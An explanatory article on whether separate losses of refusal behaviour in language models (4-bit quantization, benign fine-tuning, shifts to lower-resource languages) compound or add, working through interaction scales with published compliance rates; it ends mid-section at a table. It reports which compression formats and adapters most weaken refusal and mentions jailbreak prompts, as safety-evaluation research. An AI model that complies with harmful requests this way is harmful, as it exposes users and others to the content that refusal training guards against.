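# Testing whether separate safety degradations in language models compound or merely add

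## What does it mean for two safety losses to compound?

Safety degradation is a weakening of a language model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary development and use can cause it without an attacker, such as when a developer compresses the model to run on a cheaper computer, a company trains it further on its own documents, or people write to it in a language that its safety training hardly covered. Such a change to the model or its input is called a perturbation. Studies often measure one perturbation at a time, but the models people use may have two or three. The losses compound if the combined perturbations do more damage than we would predict from the separate losses.

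### Refusal and how to measure it

Models learn to refuse through fine-tuning, in which developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. For safety, those examples pair harmful queries with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes this method and its main side effect, which is that the model also learns to react to innocent wording that happens to occur in the harmful queries, and so refuses some harmless requests. Some developers have moved away from plain refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but gave GPT-5 Thinking "safe-completion" training, which aims at a safe answer instead of a yes-or-no decision about refusing. Refusal counts are therefore less informative for models trained on safe completions.

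The usual measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even where nobody is attacking anything. To get it, a researcher takes a benchmark (a fixed list of harmful requests), sends each request to the model, and has a judge label each reply. The judge is usually another language model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in words is:

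harmful compliance rate = replies that the judge labels unsafe ÷ requests in the benchmark

AdvBench and HarmBench are two common lists of harmful requests, and *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) draws on that tradition to compare refusal in English and Somali. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave 300 requests from a third list, SORRY-Bench, to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Their judge classified 44 of the replies (14.67%) as fulfilling the request.

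The refusal rate need not equal 100% minus the compliance rate, because a model may ramble, misunderstand, or give a vague answer that neither refuses nor helps. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) reports both rates for a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, before any change to it. In English, the paper's judge flagged 6.9% of the model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe or controversial and labelled 71.1% as refusals, so at least 22% were neither. A drop in refusals can therefore mean more harmful answers or just more confused ones.

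### Three ordinary changes

Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights, the numbers set in training, in fewer bits. The original typically uses 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy has only sixteen possible values, so the software divides the weights into small groups, spreads sixteen levels over each group's range, and rounds every weight to the nearest level. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) mainly tested a format with groups of 64, which uses 4.5 bits per weight once the numbers that record each group's levels are included. The copy takes up about a quarter of the space and is nearly as capable, but every weight is slightly off, and the errors can change whether the model refuses or complies when it was already close to doing either. The people who compress a model are often not the people who tested it. *Economies of Open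 Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) sampled the most popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found that quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that repackage other developers' models accounted for more than a fifth of all recent downloads.

A language shift leaves the model's weights unchanged but puts the same request in a language other than the one in which safety training was strongest. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) notes that a model that refuses in English will often comply in a lower-resource language, meaning one with little text to train on. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that the model's internal state still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in languages where refusal had fallen. This suggests that the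 model does register the harm, in some sense, but fails to refuse, rather than understanding the request too poorly to notice the harm. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) adds that people who just write in their own language, with no intent to get around safeguards, can get less protection than people who write in English, though the size of the gap differs a great deal between languages.

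Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data, such as a few thousand customer-support dialogues. *When Safety Routing Breaks* defines this data as containing neither harmful content nor examples of refusal. Training makes the example answers more probable, so it doesn't directly encourage unsafe behaviour or reinforce refusal. Refusal often weakens anyway, by amounts that depend on the data and the model. As in the language case, the model still seems to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this from a set of 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. The similarity suggests that both changes may act on the same step, between recognising harm and refusing. If they do, there is little reason to assume that each would do the same damage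 with or without the other.

One model can easily end up with all three. Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026), in *Soro*, built a chatbot for schools in Tajikistan. They started from Google's open model Gemma 3, trained it on 1.9 billion tokens (word fragments) of Tajik text, tuned it on 40,000 teacher-style examples in Tajik, and made 4-bit copies of the result. For the larger version this cut memory from 54 to 13.5 gigabytes, and average accuracy on multiple-choice tests in Tajik slipped only from 63.8% to 62.3%. The pilot covers 100 schools. Those in cities can use a central server, and the team is evaluating compressed copies that would run on local hardware in rural schools with poor connections. A pupil there would be writing Tajik to a fine-tuned, quantized model. The accuracy figures are good news for the lessons, but they carry no information about what that model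 does with a harmful request. (The team does filter the model's output for some kinds of inappropriate content.)

This case is ordinary. Nikkumbh and colleagues describe a typical deployment in which a business fine-tunes a small multilingual model on harmless support data, serves it in English, Korean and Chinese, and then often rechecks safety only in English or only in the languages of the training data. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes a project to run mental-health decision support on the user's own device. Its developers merge the fine-tuned additions into the model before quantizing it to 4 bits. That is the usual order, and *Q-realign* (2026) treats quantization as an almost inevitable step between fine-tuning and release.

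### The two-by-two table

The simplest experiment has two changes, A and B, and four models or conditions, with neither change, A alone, B alone, or both. Each has a harmful compliance rate *p* with two subscript digits, the first for A and the second for B, so *p*₁₀ is the rate with A alone.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | *p*₀₀ (baseline) | *p*₀₁ (B only) |
| **With A** | *p*₁₀ (A only) | *p*₁₁ (both) |

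An interaction is present when the effect of one change depends on whether the other is there. The interaction contrast measures it:

contrast = *p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀

Suppose A is 4-bit quantization and B is benign fine-tuning. The untouched model complies with 5% of harmful requests, the quantized one with 15%, the fine-tuned one with 20%. Separately, then, the losses are 10 and 15 percentage points. If they add, the model with both changes should comply with 5 + 10 + 15 = 30%. These numbers are invented, and the last cell could come out in any of these ways:

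| Outcome | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 0 |
| Super-additive | 5% | 15% | 20% | 45% | +15 points |
| Sub-additive | 5% | 15% | 20% | 22% | −8 points |

The contrast is also called a difference in differences. In the super-additive row, quantizing the original model adds 10 points (from 5% to 15%), while quantizing the fine-tuned model adds 25 (from 20% to 45%). The contrast is the difference between those two increases, 15 points. Comparing the effects of fine-tuning gives the same result, since fine-tuning adds 15 points at full precision and 30 at 4 bits. The contrast is a property of the two changes together, so it makes no sense to ask which one caused it.

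The contrast is easier to understand one request at a time, assuming that each model always gives the same reply to the same request and counting only requests that the original model refuses. A request that the model still refuses under A alone and under B alone, but complies with under both, counts +1 towards the contrast. A request that it complies with under A alone, under B alone and under both counts −1, because the sum of the separate losses includes it twice and the combined loss includes it once. A request that it complies with under A, with or without B, but refuses under B alone counts zero. Super-additive loss therefore comes from requests that the model complies with only when both changes are present, and sub-additive loss can come from requests that it complies with under either change alone. Real benchmarks may well contain both kinds of request, and because the contrast is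 an average, it can be zero even when the changes interact on many requests in both directions.

"Compounding" is slightly looser than "super-additive". It means that the combined loss is larger than a stated prediction of what would happen if the two losses did not interact. Adding percentage points gives one such prediction, but others are defensible, and the same four numbers can show compounding on one scale and none on another. Anyone who reports that two losses compound therefore has to say which prediction the combined loss exceeded.

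### When a change makes the model refuse more

So far both changes have done harm, but a perturbation can also strengthen refusal. *Silent Alarm* (2026) mentions this as a known possibility for compression, and Kaya measured it in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. The model complied with 45.0% of a set of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to slip past refusal) at full precision and with 34.8% after 4-bit quantization, a fall of 10.3 points. It switched from compliance to refusal on 54 requests and from refusal to compliance on 13. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In a different test, Kaya forced the first eight tokens of a compliant answer on the model and measured how often it went on to produce harmful content. For another small model, Qwen2.5-3B,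 that rate rose from 18.0% at full precision to 24.2% at 4 bits. A third model showed no significant shift in either test.

Agnihotri and colleagues found that quantizing a single model, Qwen3-4B, lowered its compliance in some copies and raised it in another. The original model complied with 14.67% of 300 SORRY-Bench requests. The rate fell to 13.33% in an 8-bit copy and 11.00% in a 4-bit copy made with AWQ, but rose to 19.00% in a 4-bit copy made with a simpler method. These are differences of 4 to 13 replies, so chance may account for some of them. I would not rely much on this result alone, but it agrees with Kaya's.

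Effects of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose the baseline is 20%, fine-tuning alone raises it to 30%, quantization alone lowers it to 10%, and the model with both changes is at 20%. The contrast is zero because the two effects add exactly. A tester who compared only the first model with the last would conclude that nothing had happened, and would miss that the fine-tuned model is at 30% without quantization.

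### What depends on the answer

If losses add, safety testing takes fairly few measurements. A developer can test the quantized model in English, the original model in Tajik and the fine-tuned model at full precision, then add up the losses to predict the total loss in the model that the school will run. Suppose a developer supports eight levels of compression, ten languages and five fine-tuned versions, counting the original in each case. Testing one change at a time takes 21 measurements, including the baseline, while testing every combination takes 400.

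If losses do not add, those 21 measurements can mislead the developer. When the combined loss is super-additive, every single-change test may look tolerable even though the deployed combination is bad, and when it is sub-additive, the developer may reject a model that would have been acceptable. Either way, somebody has to test the combination itself. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey of compression techniques, warns that even after this one change, safety results for a full-precision model do not automatically carry over to a low-bit version.

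Kaya's experiments give a reason to doubt that safety losses simply add. To find out why refusal shifted in 4-bit copies, Kaya built artificial copies whose weights were off by the same amount as in the real ones but in a different pattern. When the errors were shuffled or replaced with random noise, the average shift was close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B, −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B). When the real errors were reversed in sign, the estimated shift reversed too, though neither reversed copy on its own differed significantly from the original. Refusal therefore depended on the particular rounding errors, not just their size. Those errors depend on the weights being rounded, and fine-tuning changes the weights, so quantizing a fine-tuned model perturbs it somewhat differently than quantizing the original. Kaya did not test fine-tuned models, so these results are a reason to test the combination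 but not enough to predict the outcome.

### How large and how consistent are the single effects?

An additive prediction is only as reliable as the single effects it adds up. For quantization, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of how erratic these effects are. The audit tests whether developers can skip safety tests if a compressed model still writes well. It covers six models from four families, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and format, of which six are baselines and 45 are compressed copies. Most of the copies use GGUF, a file format for running models locally that offers precision levels down to about 2 bits. Eleven use AWQ or GPTQ, 4-bit methods that choose the rounding based on sample text.

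Each of the 51 rows got the same tests, with 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. Kadadekar labelled a row "hidden danger" if quality rose or fell by no more than 2 points while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine rows qualified, with refusal down by 12 to 68 points, and a tenth narrowly missed the quality limit. In the table, BERTScore measures how closely a model's text matches a reference text in meaning.

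| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
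| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ copies, though the audit included only eleven copies of those types. In contrast, no GGUF copy at 4 bits or above changed its refusal rate by more than 2.73 points, as scored by the judge model. Two copies with nominally the same 4 bits per weight can therefore differ by tens of points in refusal rate.

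The largest losses are too big for the limitations below to explain, but their exact sizes are uncertain. By the judge's labels, the largest change in refusal was 56.8 points among the AWQ copies and 51.4 among the GPTQ copies, smaller than the top figures in the table. Among the 3-bit GGUF copies it was 8.2, which would put the 3-bit Llama copy below the ten-point line. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten rows changed category. No humans checked the labels, and all the prompts were single messages in English.

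Kadadekar also measured how quality and safety changed together within each model as compression increased. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. For BERTScore and refusal, it was positive for three models and negative for three. But each correlation is based on only a handful of compressed copies, and even if the true correlations were all zero, six models would show mixed signs about 97% of the time by chance. Kadadekar therefore treats the result as a rough screen. It undercuts the idea of a dependable link between quality and safety, which a developer would need in order to skip safety tests, but it doesn't establish that the models truly differ in direction.

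Comparing the audit with Kaya's study also shows how little can be inferred from a label such as "AWQ". Both tested an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B, but Kadadekar found that refusal fell by 22.7 points, while Kaya found a change in compliance of only +1.0 point, well within the noise. These results do not contradict each other, because the two studies used different software to make the copies and different requests to test them. But they do mean that the figure in the "A only" cell of a two-by-two table has to come from the same build (one particular compressed copy, made with one method and one setting) and the same requests as the rest of the table, rather than from someone else's paper.

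## Why can the same results show compounding on one scale and not on another?

In the invented super-additive example, compliance is 5% in the untouched model, 15% after quantization, 20% after fine-tuning and 45% after both. Quantization adds 10 percentage points to the untouched model's rate. If it also added 10 points to the fine-tuned model's rate, the model with both changes would comply with 30% of requests, so 45% is 15 points worse than expected and the losses compound. But quantization also triples the untouched model's rate. If it tripled the fine-tuned model's rate too, the model with both changes would comply with 60% of requests, so 45% is better than expected. Both predictions assume that quantization has the same effect on the two models, but the first measures that effect as a difference and the second as a ratio. The predictions differ because the two models start from different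 rates.

### Three ways to measure an interaction

Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define the interaction in a two-by-two experiment on three scales. With the rates labelled as before, the definitions are:

- **Percentage points:** the interaction contrast defined earlier, which is 0 without an interaction.
- **Ratio of rates:** (*p*₁₁ × *p*₀₀) ÷ (*p*₁₀ × *p*₀₁), which is 1 without an interaction.
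- **Log-odds:** *L*₁₁ − *L*₁₀ − *L*₀₁ + *L*₀₀, where *L* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). This is also 0 without an interaction.

The odds are the share of requests the model fulfils divided by the share it doesn't, so a rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. Walter and Belo use a ratio of odds ratios for the third scale, and the log-odds contrast is the logarithm of that ratio. The next table keeps the first three rates at 5%, 15% and 20% and varies only the last.

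| Rate with both changes | Contrast in points | Ratio of ratios | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | −8 | 0.37 | −1.09 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| 45% | +15 | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| 60% | +30 | 1.00 | +0.58 |
| 70% | +40 | 1.17 | +1.02 |

Below 30%, the combined loss is smaller than predicted on all three scales, and above 60% it is larger than predicted on all three. Between those rates, whether the losses appear to compound depends on the scale. The 45% result is super-additive in percentage points, less than multiplicative in ratios, and shows almost no interaction in log-odds.

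Suppose A alone adds *a* points to the baseline rate *p*₀₀, and B alone adds *b* points. If the effects add in points, the combined rate is *p*₀₀ + *a* + *b*. If they multiply, it is *p*₀₀ + *a* + *b* + *ab*/*p*₀₀. The two predictions differ by *ab*/*p*₀₀, so they match only if A or B has no effect on its own. In the example, the difference is 10 × 15 ÷ 5 = 30 points.

So if both changes have an effect, they must interact in points, in ratios, or in both. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the same rule for medical studies. When log-odds are included, two changes that both have an effect will interact on at least two of the three scales, unless the rates are symmetric around 50%. For example, rates of 20%, 50%, 50% and 80% show no interaction in points or log-odds, but their ratio of ratios is 0.64.

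The direction of the disagreement is also predictable. Katsoulis and Bamia (2020), in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, show that effects that multiply are super-additive and effects that add are sub-multiplicative. This holds when both factors raise the risk, because *ab* is positive. If one factor raises the risk and the other lowers it, *ab* is negative and both relationships reverse.

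With ratios, the answer also depends on whether the researcher counts compliance or refusal. Suppose every reply in the example is one or the other, so that the refusal rates are 95% for the original model, 85% after quantization, 80% after fine-tuning and 55% after both. Quantization preserves 85/95 of the original model's refusals. If it preserved the same share of the fine-tuned model's, the final refusal rate would be 71.6%, but it is only 55%. The combined result is therefore worse than the ratio prediction when measured by refusal, although it was better when measured by compliance. Points and log-odds don't have this problem, since switching from compliance to refusal only flips the sign of the contrast.

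When all four rates are low, ratios and log-odds give nearly the same answer, because the share of unfulfilled requests is close to 1, so the odds are close to the rate. The choice between them matters mainly when some rates are well above 10%, which is common for small open models.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

*Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects add. *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) gives an example with 1,000 simulated data points, in which two variables have additive effects on the logarithm of an outcome. The estimated interaction is not significant in a regression on the logarithm (−0.02, standard error 0.03), but it is large in a regression on the untransformed outcome (7.38, standard error 0.65).

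In a two-by-two table, rescaling can remove an interaction whenever each change moves the rate in the same direction with and without the other. Even the interaction in the 70% row above disappears on a scale that compresses high rates enough. But there may be no good reason to use such a scale. Berrington de González and Cox say interpretability should come first. They give the example of a cube root, which may well remove an interaction but makes little sense unless the outcome is a volume.

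If one degradation reverses the direction of another's effect, no order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction. Suppose the original model complies with 20% of requests and its quantized copy with 15%, while the fine-tuned model complies with 30% and its quantized copy with 40%. Quantization lowers compliance in the original model but raises it in the fine-tuned one. A scale that keeps the rates in order can change the size of those two differences but not their signs, so the contrast is positive on every such scale. Statisticians call this a qualitative or crossover interaction.

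Berrington de González and Cox say that reversals are relatively rare in medicine but usually important. In their example, users of one type of hormone-replacement therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of non-users among women with a body mass index under 25, but 0.67 times the risk among women with an index of 30 or more. They add that a formal test should usually check whether chance could explain a reversal. Reversals are more plausible with quantization than their rarity in medicine might suggest, since Kaya found that quantization can lower compliance as well as raise it.

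The distinction matters most when a researcher uses the rates to draw conclusions about something they measure only indirectly. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) makes this argument about memory research. Suppose people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in another. Whether forgetting is faster in that condition depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the probability of a correct answer. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship, all of them rising. Forgetting was faster in that condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under the third, and slower under the fourth. If all we know is that better memories produce more correct answers, only crossover interactions support a conclusion about memory itself.

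The claim that fine-tuning makes refusal more fragile under quantization is about an underlying tendency to refuse, but the evidence is the percentage of replies that are refusals. Even if fine-tuning and quantization together lower that percentage by more points than the sum of their separate effects, this doesn't establish the claim unless we know, or are willing to assume, how the tendency translates into percentages.

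Counting only reversals as interactions would be a mistake because, as Berrington de González and Cox warn, it would overlook interesting and important cases. If a combination of degradations raises compliance to 70% when 30% was expected, that matters to whoever deploys the model, whether or not the interaction disappears on some other scale.

### Floors, ceilings and the logistic product term

Percentages are bounded at 0 and 100, and this alone can produce an interaction in percentage points. Suppose each of two perturbations adds exactly 1.5 to the log-odds of compliance, regardless of the other. There is then no interaction in log-odds, but the interaction in percentage points depends entirely on the model's baseline compliance rate.

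| Starting log-odds | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Contrast in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 50.0% | +18.3 |
| −1.5 | 18.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 81.8% | 0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 95.3% | −18.3 |

The curve from log-odds to percentages is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. In the top row, the first perturbation moves the model along the flat part and adds 13.5 points. The second then acts on a model that has reached the steep part, and adds 31.8. In the bottom row, the steep part comes first and the flat part second. A well-defended model will therefore tend to show super-additive losses, and a weakly defended one will tend to show sub-additive losses, even if the perturbations act in the same way on both.

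In the bottom row, adding the separate losses predicts a combined rate of 113.5%, which is impossible. Even a model that complied with every request would have a contrast of −13.5 points, so a sub-additive result was certain before anyone tested the combination.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) found that wrapping harmful requests in published jailbreak templates raised compliance in twelve real models. The increase varied much more across models in percentage points (7.6 to 59.0) than in log-odds (1.7 to 2.9).

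Many researchers analyse yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which adds effects in log-odds. For two changes the model is:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂B + β₁₂AB

A and B are 1 if the change is present and 0 if not. The coefficient β₁₂ on the product term is the contrast in log-odds. It is easy to mistake it for the interaction in probabilities, which Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed can have the opposite sign. In the example that opened this section, β₁₂ is −0.02 and the contrast in points is +15. To get the interaction in probabilities, Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, convert each of the four cells back into a probability and then take the difference in differences:

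F(β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₁₂) − F(β₀ + β₁) − F(β₀ + β₂) + F(β₀)

F is the S-shaped function 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u)). The significance test that standard software prints beside β₁₂ doesn't apply to the contrast in points, which needs its own standard error. Economists used to confuse the two almost always. Norton and colleagues cite a review of 13 journals that found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 with interaction terms in non-linear models, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly. Ordinary linear regression avoids the confusion because, with two on-off factors, its product coefficient is exactly the contrast in points, as Ding notes.

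The problem gets worse when the regression also includes variables that describe the requests. A model almost never fulfils some requests on a benchmark and fulfils others half the time. The same set of coefficients can produce a positive contrast in points for the first group and a negative one for the second. If half the requests started at −3 and half at 0, the average contrast in the table above would be exactly zero, even though neither half has a contrast of zero.

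Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, distinguishes conceptual from mechanical interactions. In a conceptual interaction, one factor changes the influence of the other. A mechanical interaction comes from the shape of the logistic curve and is present with or without such a change. A logistic product term captures only the conceptual interaction, while the contrast in percentage points includes both.

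### A claim of amplification

The choice of scale affects how we should read the largest study of benign fine-tuning across languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) started with six small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, two each from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families. They generated 1,000 harmless English training examples and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned each model separately in each of the nine languages, with three random seeds and either one or three passes through the data, which produced 324 fine-tuned models. The study covers 357 models in total, including the six originals and 27 extra runs with other training settings.

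The fine-tuning method was LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The ratio α/r scales the adapter's changes. The main experiments used a ratio of 8, and the extra runs used a more conservative value of 2.

The team measured harmful compliance using the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench, in English and in each adapter's language. Native speakers checked the translated requests and rewrote them where necessary. A translation model put the non-English replies into English before a judge model labelled them. Reviewers found 99% of the sampled Hindi reply translations accurate and 94% of the Portuguese, but only 74% for Irish and for Tagalog.

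The results varied by model and language. In Gemma-3-1B, fine-tuning in any language except Irish sharply raised compliance with harmful requests, often doubling it. In Qwen3-0.6B, compliance mostly fell, but the model may just have been deteriorating, because it also complied less with harmless requests. Gemma-3-4B's compliance in English barely changed after English fine-tuning, but after Portuguese fine-tuning the model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

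Hawkins and colleagues divide each model's compliance rate after fine-tuning by its rate before. In two-thirds of cases, this ratio was higher for a model fine-tuned and tested in another language than for the English adapter tested in English. Where English fine-tuning lowered compliance, fine-tuning in other languages often lowered it further. They conclude that fine-tuning in other languages typically amplifies the safety effects of fine-tuning in English.

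This is a claim about ratios, and the starting rates differed. Hawkins and colleagues note that the original models usually complied less in other languages than in English. The same rise in percentage points gives a larger ratio when the starting rate is smaller. Their published rates for Gemma-3-1B at the main setting are enough to check how much this matters.

| Adapter and test language | Before | After | Rise in points | Ratio | Rise in log-odds |
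|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.2% | 65.5% | 35.3 | 2.17 | 1.48 |
| Portuguese | 17.7% | 60.3% | 42.6 | 3.41 | 1.95 |
| Hindi | 16.6% | 42.0% | 25.4 | 2.53 | 1.29 |

Portuguese fine-tuning had a larger effect than English fine-tuning on every scale. Hindi fine-tuning had a larger effect than English only when measured as a ratio. Its effect was smaller in points and log-odds, so whether it "amplified" anything depends on the scale.

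### The same rates with the adapter held fixed

The comparison above changes both the language of the training data and the language of the test. To isolate the interaction between fine-tuning and a language shift, we have to keep the same adapter and vary only the test language. Hawkins and colleagues published the necessary rates for Gemma-3-1B but didn't calculate the contrasts, so we calculated the ones below from those rates.

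| Adapter | α/r | English, before → after | Adapter's language, before → after | Contrast in points | Ratio of ratios | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 8 | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% | +0.8 | 1.43 | +0.17 |
| Hindi | 8 | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% | −21.2 | 0.995 | −0.74 |
| Portuguese | 2 | 30.2% → 36.8% | 17.7% → 42.5% | +18.2 | 1.97 | +0.94 |
| Hindi | 2 | 30.2% → 44.8% | 16.6% → 43.3% | +12.1 | 1.76 | +0.72 |

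At the main setting, the Portuguese adapter raised compliance by almost the same number of points in English (41.8) and Portuguese (42.6), so there is no sign of an interaction on the additive scale. But because compliance started lower in Portuguese, the adapter multiplied it by 3.41, compared with 2.38 in English, and the combined rate is 1.43 times what multiplication predicts. The Hindi adapter, by contrast, multiplied compliance by about 2.5 in both languages, so the ratios show no interaction, but the combined rate is 21.2 points lower than addition predicts.

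One researcher could therefore correctly report that Portuguese compounds and Hindi is neutral, while another, working in points, could correctly report that Portuguese is neutral and Hindi is sub-additive. In log-odds, Portuguese is slightly above the prediction and Hindi is clearly below it.

These contrasts have no confidence intervals because the published table gives only average rates. If each rate is treated as coming from 440 independent replies, the contrasts in points at the main setting have a standard error of roughly 4. The true interaction for Portuguese, estimated at +0.8, could then easily be several points in either direction, but the −21.2 for Hindi would be unlikely to result from the choice of requests alone. Differences between training runs are a separate source of error, and there were only three runs per adapter.

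Unexpectedly, the language shift alone lowered compliance, from 30.2% to 17.7% in Portuguese and 16.6% in Hindi. When one change lowers compliance and the other raises it, the usual order of the scales reverses, and effects that multiply are sub-additive. It is unclear whether the lower rates reflect better safety, because a model with a billion parameters may write too poorly in Hindi to fulfil a request. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that some of the rise after fine-tuning could come from improved quality in the language. If so, part of the interaction reflects ability rather than refusal.

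At the cautious setting, both combinations exceed the prediction on all three scales. The shift to Portuguese lowers compliance by 12.5 points before fine-tuning but raises it by 5.7 points afterwards. No order-preserving scale could remove an interaction that reverses direction, though the 5.7-point increase is small enough that chance might explain it. An order-preserving scale could in principle remove the Hindi interaction, because Hindi compliance is still slightly below English after fine-tuning.

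The two settings give very different contrasts for Hindi mainly because compliance in English differed so much between them. Hindi compliance ended at 43.3% with the cautious adapter and 42.0% with the stronger one, while English compliance rose from 44.8% to 76.8%.

The published rates for Llama-3.2-1B contain a larger reversal. At the main setting, Hindi fine-tuning raised compliance in English from 34.5% to 50.5% and lowered it in Hindi from 23.0% to 13.7%. The drop in Hindi is about 41 of the 440 requests. If the drop is real, fine-tuning and language interact in this model on any scale that preserves the order of the rates, although a loss of ability in Hindi could again explain the drop.

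Hawkins and colleagues' practical advice to test a fine-tuned model in more than one language still holds. The Hindi adapter left Gemma-3-1B complying with 76.8% of harmful requests in English and 42.0% in Hindi, a difference that testing in one language would have missed. But the ratios can't support a general claim that other languages make the damage worse. Nikkumbh and colleagues tested a similar combination in Tiny Aya, and interpreting their results requires the same care about scale.

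### Which scale suits which question

Percentage points are usually the right scale for deciding whether to deploy a model, because they translate directly into numbers of harmful replies. If users send the Hindi-tuned Gemma 10,000 Hindi requests like those on the benchmark, it will fulfil about 4,200 of them. Adding the separate effects would give 6,320. In practice, the interaction means 2,120 fewer harmful replies than addition predicts, even though the ratios show no interaction.

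Katsoulis and Bamia argue for the additive scale in public health on the same grounds, since the burden on a health service depends on the number of cases. Berrington de González and Cox give an example in which the choice of scale changed the conclusion. Compared with people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, smokers had 21.7 times the risk of lung cancer, people exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times, and people with both had 43.1 times. Multiplication predicts 221.3 for people with both, and addition predicts 30.9. The observed 43.1 was significantly below the multiplicative prediction but not significantly different from the additive one. The investigators wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to help them stop smoking. Since smoking added about the same absolute risk with or without asbestos, the data gave no reason for one.

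Ratios suit questions about relative risk, such as whether fine-tuning triples compliance in every language or only in some. A stable multiplier would help a developer predict the effect on new requests with a different baseline. But ratios are unreliable when the baseline is close to zero, as it may be for a well-defended model. On a benchmark of 440 requests, a baseline of 1% differs from one of 2% by only four or five replies, but it makes every ratio twice as large. If the original model refuses everything, the ratio is undefined. Log-odds are also undefined at exactly 0% or 100%.

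For questions about mechanism, such as whether quantization and fine-tuning damage the same part of a model, log-odds are often the best of the three because they remove the simplest effects of the floor and ceiling. For this reason, Simonsohn recommends the logistic coefficient for basic research and the change in probability for applied questions. However, log-odds isolate the mechanism only if the perturbations act by shifting the log-odds. Loftus points out that knowing a curve is S-shaped is no more useful than knowing it rises, unless one also knows its exact form. Nobody has established that form for refusal, so a contrast of zero in log-odds is consistent with two independent mechanisms but doesn't demonstrate them.

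Pharmacologists have developed other predictions for combined effects, some of which don't amount to adding on any of these three scales. Researchers should choose their prediction before they see the combined result, because with several scales available they can usually find one that gives the answer they prefer. They should also publish all four rates, not just the contrast, so that others can redo the arithmetic for different questions.

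## What should the combined loss be compared with?

Adding the separate losses is one of several ways to predict the combined loss, and each rests on an assumption about how refusal fails. Suppose the original model complies with 5% of harmful requests, a quantized copy with 15% and a fine-tuned copy with 25%. The predicted compliance rate for a model with both changes then ranges from 25% to 75%, depending on the assumption.

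| Prediction | Assumption about how refusal fails | Calculation | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger single effect | The weaker change breaks only refusals that the stronger one also breaks | the larger of 15 and 25 | 25% |
| Independent routes | Each change breaks refusals regardless of what the other does | 1 − (0.85 × 0.75 ÷ 0.95) | 32.9% |
| Added points | The two changes break different refusals | 5 + 10 + 20 | 35% |
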